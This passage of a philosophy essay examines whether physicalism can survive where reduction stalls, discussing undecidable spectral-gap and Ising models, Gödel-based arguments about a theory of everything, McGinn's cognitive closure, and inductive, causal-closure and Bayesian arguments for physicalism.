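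5. They combine all this with a gapless system and add one extra state with energy zero. If the machine halts, the added energy lifts everything except the extra state, which leaves a gap. If the machine never halts, a continuous range of energies begins at the bottom, and there is no gap.

The lattice has a gap if and only if the machine halts on input n. An algorithm that could decide whether the lattice has a gap for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved is impossible.

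Experiments and simulations on finite samples can't avoid this problem. A lattice whose machine halts after a very long time looks gapless at small sizes, and then a gap suddenly opens at some larger size. No algorithm can calculate that size for every n.

Physicists had reason to hope that chains of particles would be easier, because they already had provably fast algorithms for chains with a gap, and Robinson's pattern has no one-dimensional version. When a row of tiles contains the same tile twice, whatever followed it the first time can follow it again, so the row can repeat forever. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018) overcame this with forces that divide the chain into equal segments, whose length depends on how long the machine takes to halt. The chain is gapless if the machine halts and gapped if it doesn't, the reverse of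 the earlier result.

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, had already found undecidable properties in the Ising model, a standard model of magnets. Each site is either 0 or 1 and interacts only with its neighbours. They designed blocks of sites whose lowest-energy state performs a logical operation, and joined them so that successive layers of the lattice show successive steps of something like the Game of Life. An external magnetic field on the first row sets the starting pattern. They added "magnifier" blocks that are all 1s when a particular cell is live and all 0s when it is dead, so the magnetization of the whole lattice (the proportion of 1s) depends on how many cells are live in the long run. No algorithm can work out that number for every starting pattern, so none can work out the magnetization either.

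### Does undecidable mean irreducible?

Gu and colleagues go beyond what they proved when they conclude that no one can deduce laws about such properties from the laws for individual sites, and that a theory of everything might leave some natural phenomena unexplained.

Their theorem is about infinite lattices. A finite lattice has finitely many arrangements, so a computer could in principle check them all and find the one with the lowest energy, though there would usually be far too many to check in practice. For a finite quantum lattice, it could calculate the gap as accurately as we liked. Gu and colleagues grant that most scientists would consider finite systems computable, but reply that physicists understand real materials through ideas such as phase transitions, which are sharply defined only in the infinite limit.

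This is true, but the limit helps us understand a real material only if the material is large enough to behave almost as an infinite one would. Butterfield counts deductions that use such a limit as reductions. In the undecidable models, a sample can behave quite differently from the infinite lattice until it reaches a size that might exceed any real object's. The infinite lattice would then be a poor guide to a real sample, whose behaviour a computer could in principle derive without it.

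The theorems also concern whole families of cases. No algorithm can determine whether each possible program halts, but anyone can see that "print 1 and stop" will. Similarly, physicists have proved that some models are gapped and others are gapless. A reductionist who wants to explain a particular magnet needs a proof only about that magnet, even if no method works for every magnet anyone could describe.

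For some individual lattices, however, a proof may not be available. Suppose we give the machine a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, the program never halts, and Cubitt and colleagues' lattice is gapless. But Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that this lattice is gapless either. Mathematicians who trust the axioms still have good reason to believe it is gapless. Cubitt and colleagues don't know whether any of the famous open questions about spectral gaps is as hard as this.

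This is the most serious case for the reductionist, because we have an exact description of the particles and forces and still can't derive the answer from the usual axioms. But we are missing a mathematical fact about a program, which a new force or a special law about such lattices would not help us find. The microscopic rules already fix whether there is a gap, and we can define "gap" in terms of the energies those rules allow, so this is not a case of strong emergence.

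A priori physicalists must decide how idealized their ideal reasoner is. If she can take only finitely many steps from the usual axioms, she cannot derive some truths about infinite lattices. They could let her complete infinitely many steps, or give her the truths of arithmetic to start with. Either change seems harmless, since neither gives her any non-physical information about the world.

*Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) makes the lattices slightly more natural by using forces that stay the same when we rotate the lattice by a quarter turn. But physicists designed all these models to contain a computer. Cubitt and colleagues call their own model "highly artificial" and say that each particle probably needs an enormous number of possible states. No one yet knows whether any material in nature has an undecidable gap, even in the infinite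 limit.

### A theory of everything

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) suppose that physicists will express a final theory of quantum gravity as a consistent list of axioms that includes arithmetic. By Gödel's first theorem, some true statements in the theory's language will then have no proof from its axioms. They say that these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that a complete theory must contain something non-algorithmic, and that the universe can't be a computer simulation, since a simulation would run on an algorithm.

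Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that this confuses proving things about a system with running it. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary pattern in the Game of Life will eventually settle down, yet a cheap computer can run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require knowing how the pattern ends. Redden seems right, because the conclusion about simulations follows only if getting from one moment to the next in nature requires solving an undecidable problem, and Faizal and colleagues don't show that it does.

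The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, says that the paper assumes what it needs to prove, because nobody has ever measured a provably uncomputable quantity. Measurements alone seem unable to reveal one, since any finite list of results is computable by a program that prints it. We would need a well-tested theory that predicted an uncomputable quantity.

The weakest step is from unprovable statements to black holes. Gödel's method produces a statement about numbers, and Faizal and colleagues give no reason to think that the state of any black hole depends on it. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) similarly holds that Gödel's result concerns formal reasoning, not what spacetime is like.

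Faizal and colleagues also rely on an argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no algorithm can prove. But to see that Gödel's statement about a set of axioms is true, we have to know that the axioms are consistent. With complicated axioms we often don't know this, and mathematicians have sometimes trusted axioms that turned out to be contradictory.

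Faizal and colleagues are right that no algorithm will list every truth in a language that includes arithmetic. But most physicists who hope for a theory of everything want laws that cover every physical process, not a list of every truth, and Gödel's theorems don't rule out such laws.

### What humans can understand

The philosopher Colin McGinn suggested a different kind of limit in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that property, just as a monkey can't form the concepts needed to understand what an electron is. He thought that some natural property of the brain fully explains consciousness, but that human minds are closed to that property.

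McGinn considered how we might discover P. Through introspection we learn about our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. When we look at a brain, even with instruments, we perceive only things in space, such as cells and electrical signals, and none of them seems to explain why anyone feels pain. We could try to infer P as the best explanation of what we observe in the brain, but he thought that explaining such observations would only lead us to more spatial properties.

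If McGinn is right, Mary's story is less of a threat to physicalism. The textbooks in her black-and-white room contain only the physical facts that humans can understand, so they leave out P. She could fail to deduce what red looks like even though a mind with better concepts could deduce it.

His claim about inference is doubtful, though. Physicists began with observations of ordinary objects and arrived at quantum states, which are not much like anything we can see. They used mathematics to describe what they couldn't picture. Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with monkeys fails too, because monkeys can't understand the question about electrons, whereas we seem to understand the question about consciousness. His objection has only limited force, since someone can understand a question without being able to understand its answer.

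We probably can't establish, using those same minds, that our minds are closed to P. We would expect centuries of failure if McGinn is right, but also if the problem is merely difficult, or if dualists are right and there is no such property. McGinn believed in P because he thought that consciousness arises from brains and that it would be a miracle if nothing natural explained how. A dualist who believes in basic laws linking brains to experience would say that those laws are natural too.

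## What supports physicalism where reduction stops

Physicalists believe that tables, cats and headaches are nothing over and above the physical, although nobody has derived any of them from the physics of quarks. If humans can never finish such derivations, this belief needs other support. The following argument questions whether there is enough:

1. Nobody has derived the behaviour of an ordinary thing, such as a table, from the physics of quarks.
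2. People who accept that such a derivation exists therefore rely on partial derivations and on their judgement that someone could fill in the rest.
3. Past reductions make the next one probable at best.
4. Scientists have sometimes had to change physics in order to explain something.
5. So when something remains unexplained, as consciousness does, we can't be sure that physics as we know it accounts for it.

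This could be called the stalling argument, because it starts where the derivations stall. It is hard to fault, but its conclusion is modest, since few physicalists claim to be certain. The interesting question is how confident they should be.

### Knowing that without knowing how

Reductionists usually reply that we can know that something reduces without knowing how. For example, we know that at least two people in London have the same number of hairs on their heads, even if we don't know who they are, because London has about nine million people and nobody has a million hairs. Reductionists have no such proof, so they rely on induction. They argue that scientists have found physical explanations for most of the things they have tried to explain, so they will probably find them for the rest.

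The history of physics gives some support both to those who think consciousness needs new physics and to those who doubt it. In 1890 physicists could not explain why tiny grains jitter in water, as Robert Brown had seen them do in the 1820s, or why Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein later explained the jittering with the existing molecular theory of heat, but he had to replace Newton's theory of gravity to explain Mercury's orbit. Nobody in 1890 could have told which of the two would need new physics from how puzzling they seemed. So the fact that consciousness is puzzling is poor evidence that it needs new physics, but Mercury's orbit shows that it would be a mistake to dismiss every such suggestion.

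New physics would threaten physicalism only if it added something mental to the list of basic things. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, contains nothing mental. Eugene Wigner came close to proposing such an addition in 1962, when he speculated that consciousness plays a part in the collapse of the quantum wave function. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, points out that Wigner published this in an anthology of "partly-baked ideas", and that Bohmian mechanics, a rival version of quantum mechanics, makes the same predictions without referring to minds.

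### Three hundred successes

In *Mixed Reference* (2012), Yudkowsky describes the Great Reductionist Project, the attempt to express every meaningful sentence in terms of physics and logic. Suppose a table holds a pile of two apples and a pile of three, and someone says that the numbers of apples in the piles multiply to six. Yudkowsky thinks this sentence combines a physical fact about apples with a logical fact about multiplication. Six isn't a count of the apples, since there are only five, but the sentence isn't pure arithmetic either, since eating an apple would make it false. His Great Reductionist Thesis is that people will eventually be able to treat everything meaningful in this way. He regards any theory that needs a third ingredient, such as basic experiences, as an unfinished reduction.

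A commenter on the post asks how confident we should be in the thesis. One answer is that after about 300 successes, we should be very confident that the next case will succeed, but give a substantial probability to a failure before the 1,000th.

Laplace's rule of succession puts numbers on this. Suppose that every attempted reduction has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, and that before the first attempt all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The probability of n successes in a row is then the average value of pⁿ:

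∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

If we have already seen n successes, the probability that the next m attempts all succeed is:

[1/(n + m + 1)] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 300 successes, the next attempt has a 301/302 chance of succeeding, or about 99.7 percent. The chance that all of the next 700 succeed is 301/1001, or about 30 percent.

Physicalism is a claim about everything, so the lower figure looks more relevant. But Laplace's rule is biased against such claims. It treats p = 1 as one of infinitely many equally likely values, so it gives a probability of zero to the claim that reductions never fail, however long the record. Someone who takes that claim seriously from the start will get very different results:

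| Probability, before any evidence, that reductions never fail | Next case succeeds | Next 700 all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 30% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 10% | 99.99% | 98% |

The record should make almost anyone confident about the next case, but how confident they should be about all the others depends heavily on what they thought beforehand.

Yudkowsky's own bets follow the same pattern. In the discussion of *Mixed Reference*, he gives the whole project about a 50 percent chance of working. He is 95 percent confident that it will work on the next problem if that is one of the two that especially confuse him, and more than 99 percent confident if it is one that confuses him less. One is how to reason about our own existence when there might be many copies of us. The other is what makes some quantum outcomes more likely than others, which he jokingly calls "magical reality-fluid".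 These bets are consistent. If there were 14 independent problems, each with a 95 percent chance of being solved, the chance of solving all of them would be just under half.

The 50 percent is not Yudkowsky's probability that physicalism is true. He would count the project as a failure if quantum probabilities needed a basic ingredient of their own, but a physicalist could accept that ingredient as part of physics.

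### Are the cases alike?

One objection is that the thesis has a perfect record only because its supporters reclassify each failure as a reduction that nobody has worked out yet. This is a fair criticism of the count of 300 successes. If another 100 attempts had stalled and we counted them as failures, Laplace's rule would put the chance of success on the next attempt at 301/402, or about 75 percent. But that is too harsh, since Brownian motion would have counted as a failure for almost 80 years. It seems better to leave stalled cases out and say in advance what would count as a real failure, such as a type of neuron that kept firing when its chemistry implied that it shouldn't.

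There is also no obvious way to count successes. Chemists who explain the melting points of a thousand compounds with one method could claim a thousand successes or just one.

Even an agreed count of successes could mislead, because scientists tend to solve the easy problems first. A student who gets the 30 easiest exam questions right shouldn't be expected to score as well on the last ten. This matters less where doubters picked the hard cases in advance. Vitalists predicted that chemistry would never explain living things, and Broad suspected that physics would never explain chemical bonds. Explaining a few such cases is better evidence than explaining hundreds of melting points.

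Dualists also picked consciousness in advance, but it may differ in kind from the earlier cases. Ismael notes in *Why physics should care about the mind* that physics has no special difficulty with brains and bodies, which obey the same laws as trees and planets. But physicists lack a way to describe the mind in the terms of physical theory. In Kim's example of jade, a thousand green pieces of jadeite tell us little about the colour of nephrite. Similarly, a thousand explanations of what things do may tell us little about how experiences feel.

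A reductionist can answer that life also seemed a special case. But vitalists mostly doubted that chemistry could explain what organisms do, such as grow and heal. Chalmers thinks something would remain unexplained even if we explained everything people do. The record is therefore strong evidence that scientists can explain the behaviour of conscious creatures in physical terms, but much weaker evidence that they can explain what it is like to be one.

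### The unity of science

In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam defended the unity of science as a "working hypothesis", meaning something that scientists have good reason to believe and to use as a guide to research. They described six levels, from social groups down through living things, cells, molecules and atoms to elementary particles. They proposed that scientists could eventually reduce the theories at each level to theories about the level below. (Fodor's paper about Gresham's law has the mocking subtitle "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis".)

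Oppenheim and Putnam relied both on completed reductions and on the fact that things at higher levels came from things at lower ones. Atoms existed before molecules, and molecules before cells. The same is true of individuals, since every human brain develops from a single cell.

This evidence has an advantage over the track record because scientists didn't choose the cases it covers for being easy. Brains have the same kind of history as bacteria. But the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Oppenheim and Putnam wanted, because the history of the universe is compatible with Broad's view that new laws apply once particles are in the right arrangement.

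### The argument from causal closure

The causal argument starts from what experiences do, so it avoids the question of how they feel. It uses the premises of Kim's exclusion argument to argue against dualism. If mental events have physical effects, causal closure is true, and those effects don't all have two separate sufficient causes, then mental events are physical events. Causal closure is the premise that needs scientific evidence.

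David Papineau argues that this premise was a discovery. Newton's laws of motion describe what forces do but not which forces exist, so an eighteenth-century Newtonian could believe that minds exert forces of their own. In the 1840s physicists concluded that total energy never changes, which ruled out forces that create energy from nothing. In the 1890s Max Rubner found that the heat dogs gave off matched the energy in their food to within about 1 percent. But a mind might steer a brain with far less than 1 percent of that energy, or return any energy it took.

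The better evidence came from twentieth-century physiologists, who studied cells in detail and found no special forces. In 1952, for instance, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed how flows of sodium and potassium ions produce the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre.

Melnyk argues by induction from such findings. Scientists have found sufficient physical causes for many physical effects without having to assume physicalism, and these cases are evidence that all physical effects have such causes. The worry about easy cases applies here too, because physiologists have traced the causes of a nerve pulse but not those of a decision to change jobs. But the worry is smaller than before, because the neurons involved in decisions also work by moving ions. A nonphysical mind would therefore have to act on parts that behave normally whenever anyone tests them.

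Tiehen is a physicalist, but in *Explaining Causal Closure* he argues that reductive physicalists can't use Melnyk's induction. Since they explain closure by saying that there are no nonphysical events, they should agree that if there were any, some would have physical effects. But then they can't also claim that the observed cases show closure to be true whether or not there are nonphysical events. Similarly, if you thought that your samples of copper would stop conducting electricity if they were slightly warmer, you couldn't infer from them that all copper conducts, since some copper is warmer.

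Tiehen prefers to infer physicalism directly from the evidence. If nonphysical minds moved our bodies, we would expect scientists to find some physical effects without sufficient physical causes. They have found no clear example, and the best explanation for this is that every event is physical.

Suppose scientists have traced 100 causal chains in nervous systems, and each would have a 5 percent chance of containing a visible gap if dualism were true. The chance of finding no gaps under dualism would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If physicalism predicts no gaps at all, finding none favours it by about 170 to 1. The true figure is probably lower because the chains are not independent. If a nonphysical mind never interferes with one squid's nerves, such interference is probably absent in other squid too.

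The two versions of the argument have different implications if the zombie argument persuades us that experience is nonphysical. Papineau thinks we would have to conclude that experience has no physical effects. Tiehen thinks we would lose our reason to believe in closure and should expect to find gaps somewhere in the brain. Papineau's answer seems better for the processes that physiologists have studied closely without finding a gap, since an argument about zombies can't create one there, while Tiehen's seems better for the rest.

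Neither version refutes epiphenomenalists, who can accept closure. Tiehen thinks they are making excuses for a failed prediction, like someone who says that unicorns exist but never leave hoofprints. The comparison is a little unfair, because epiphenomenalists are proposing a theory about something we already know exists, since everyone has been in pain. But their theory is still hard to believe, because it implies that pain has never caused anyone to cry out.

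### The physics of everyday matter

Physiologists can't examine every neuron, but physicists may be able to rule out hidden causes in another way. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, makes this argument with what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity. The Core Theory isn't a theory of everything, since it doesn't explain dark matter or the Big Bang. Carroll argues that it is nevertheless complete for everyday life. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

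1. The Core Theory is an effective field theory. Theories of this type specify the range of energies and interaction strengths in which they apply.
2. Physicists have tested the theory thoroughly in a range that includes everyday life. A typical chemical reaction in the brain releases around one electronvolt of energy or less, while the largest particle collider reaches more than 13 trillion.
3. An undiscovered particle could affect a brain only by interacting with the particles in it. If it interacted strongly enough to matter, physicists would already have produced it in colliders or noticed its effects.
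4. They would also have noticed any new long-range force strong enough to matter, because they have measured the forces between ordinary objects very precisely.
5. So future discoveries will not change which laws govern the particles in a brain.

Carroll uses this conclusion to pose a dilemma for people who think that mind is a basic feature of reality. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), he argues that if mental features change how particles behave, they conflict with very well-tested laws, and if they don't, it is hard to see what they would help to explain. Carroll claims to know that consciousness is physical, but he writes in the blog post *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* that he has no good ideas about how it works.

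The selection of easy cases is also a problem for Carroll. Collider experiments involve a few particles at a time, whereas a brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms. Broad could say that a law about complex wholes wouldn't appear in such experiments, and Cartwright could say that they support the theory only in conditions like those of the experiment. Carroll can reply that in the Core Theory, what a field does at a point depends only on conditions at and immediately around that point, so an electron cannot respond to the fact that it is in a brain.

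This reply relies on the theory whose completeness Broad would question. But physicists have also tested the theory in crystals and other large pieces of matter, and they haven't found electrons following new laws there. Carroll has given a good reason to think that a special law for brains would be unlike anything else in physics, though he hasn't shown that such a law is impossible.

The other half of the dilemma is less convincing, because epiphenomenalists and Russellian monists can accept the Core Theory unchanged. They introduce mental features to explain why there is any experience, not how people behave. So Carroll's argument strongly supports causal closure in the brain, but it doesn't show that the physical facts necessitate experience.

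### Will future physics keep what current physics has?

Carroll is confident about the Core Theory only within its range. Gyenis looks for a form of physicalism that would survive if physicists replaced their theories completely.

He defines a kind of supervenience between theories. Let e_T(R) be the set of descriptions that theory T can successfully apply to a region R of space and time. Theory T supervenes on theory T′ if, for any two regions R₁ and R₂:

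e_T(R₁) ≠ e_T(R₂) → e_T′(R₁) ≠ e_T′(R₂)

T supervenes on T′ if any two regions that differ under T also differ under T′. For example, thermodynamics supervenes on the mechanics of molecules because two boxes of gas that differ in temperature must also differ in how their molecules move. The two theories don't have to share any concepts or have the same ontology.

Gyenis's argument has three steps:

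1. The current special sciences, including psychology, supervene on current physics.
2. So far, later physics has always kept earlier physics' ability to tell things apart, so future physics will probably keep current physics' ability.
3. If psychology supervenes on current physics, and current physics on future physics, then psychology supervenes on future physics.

He calls the reasoning in step 2 an "optimistic meta-induction", in contrast to the well-known pessimistic one. The pessimistic argument is that past physicists believed in many things that don't exist, so current physicists probably do too. Both conclusions could be true. Astronomers no longer believe in Ptolemy's epicycles, but they can still distinguish all the planetary movements that Ptolemy could.

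Gyenis illustrates the historical claim but doesn't try to prove it. One possible counterexample is N-rays, a form of radiation that René Blondlot thought he could detect in the early 1900s. A visiting physicist showed that Blondlot couldn't detect anything, so physicists gave up an ability they only thought they had. Gyenis also argues that physicists are very unlikely to discard a theory that lets them distinguish things they couldn't distinguish with any other accepted theory. This makes the induction safe, but partly because he counts every accepted theory as part of physics.

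Gyenis tests his view against experience by adapting the story of Mary. Two women in separate rooms know all the physics of red but have never seen it. Suppose that only one of them learns what red looks like, while the rooms remain physically alike in every way physicists can measure. Psychologists could not discover this by asking the women, because if one said "yes" and the other "no", the air in the two rooms would move differently. Gyenis thinks that every other method psychologists have would also reveal a difference between the women only if physicists could measure one between the rooms.

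This is persuasive, but only about differences that psychologists can detect. If one woman experienced red and the other merely answered as if she had, neither psychologists nor physicists would notice. Gyenis accepts that such a difference is logically possible, but replies that we should have little confidence that two places differ in a way no empirical theory can detect.

That seems a good principle, but Chalmers can accept it. On his view, two physically identical women could have different experiences only in a world with different laws, and Gyenis compares only regions of the actual world. The optimistic induction is a good answer to people who worry about changes in physics, but it is compatible with Chalmers's dualism.

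### From correlation to necessity

Every argument for physicalism based on observation faces the problem that some dualists would expect the same observations. Damage to one part of the visual cortex can leave people seeing only shades of grey, and a large enough dose of ether makes anyone unconscious. A physicalist who thinks that experiences are brain states expects findings like these, but so does a dualist who thinks that basic laws link experiences to brain states.

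Let I be the claim that experiences are brain states, L the claim that basic laws link the two, and E the evidence. Bayes's theorem implies:

P(I | E) / P(L | E) = [P(E | I) / P(E | L)] × [P(I) / P(L)]

If I and L make the evidence equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the evidence doesn't change the odds. More correlations of the same kind wouldn't change them either. Observations can count against dualism only when it predicts gaps in the physical causes of behaviour.

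Physicalists therefore need some other reason to go from "this always happens under our laws" to "this happens in every possible world". Their main one is simplicity, which was also Smart's reason for rejecting dualism. An a posteriori physicalist posits fewer things than a dualist but may need as many statements, because each of the dualist's laws may have to be replaced by an underived identity.

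Simplicity is hard to measure, even for physicalists. In *Is the Mentaculus the Best System of Our World?*, Hemmo and Shenker compare their own theory with David Albert and Barry Loewer's, the Mentaculus. Both theories aim to cover everything. The Mentaculus consists of the laws of mechanics, the Past Hypothesis and a rule for assigning probabilities. Hemmo and Shenker start from our observations and accept mechanics as a good explanation of them. They think they can derive the Past Hypothesis and the probability rule, if these are true, so they consider their own theory simpler.

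But Albert made the Past Hypothesis a law to avoid the conclusion that our memories are probably false. Hemmo and Shenker reply that our observations might be partly false. Their view requires fewer laws, while Albert and Loewer's gives us more assurance that we can trust our memories, and it isn't obvious which advantage matters more.

Smart's argument is easier to assess, because dualists clearly believe in additional properties and laws. If both theories account for everything we know, simplicity favours physicalism. Dualists deny that physicalism does, because they think it leaves out what experience is like. Simplicity can't settle that disagreement, but it does mean dualists need a good argument for the properties and laws they add.

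### Explanation without derivation

Even if scientists never derive the facts about consciousness from physics, they can still explain a good deal. For example, doctors relied on anaesthesia long before they had any idea how it worked.

After a public demonstration of ether in 1846, surgeons knew that patients who breathed enough of it didn't feel the knife. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in oil work at lower concentrations, which helped chemists predict how strong a new anaesthetic would be. Both findings were correlations, and neither explained why anyone loses consciousness.

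Higher-level laws can explain events without being derived from physics. Psychologists know that people rarely form memories while deeply unconscious, which explains why a particular patient can't remember an operation and implies that the patient might have remembered something after a much smaller dose of anesthetic. Economists use Gresham's law in the same way. These explanations are good, but dualists can use them too.

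Identities between mental and physical states would explain even more, and Block and Stalnaker defend positing them for that reason. If being conscious is being in a certain brain state, scientists would only have to explain why ether removes that state to explain why it makes people unconscious. But most of the evidence for such an identity consists of correlations that a dualist's law linking brain states to consciousness would also predict, so an anaesthetist would give a patient the same dose on either view.
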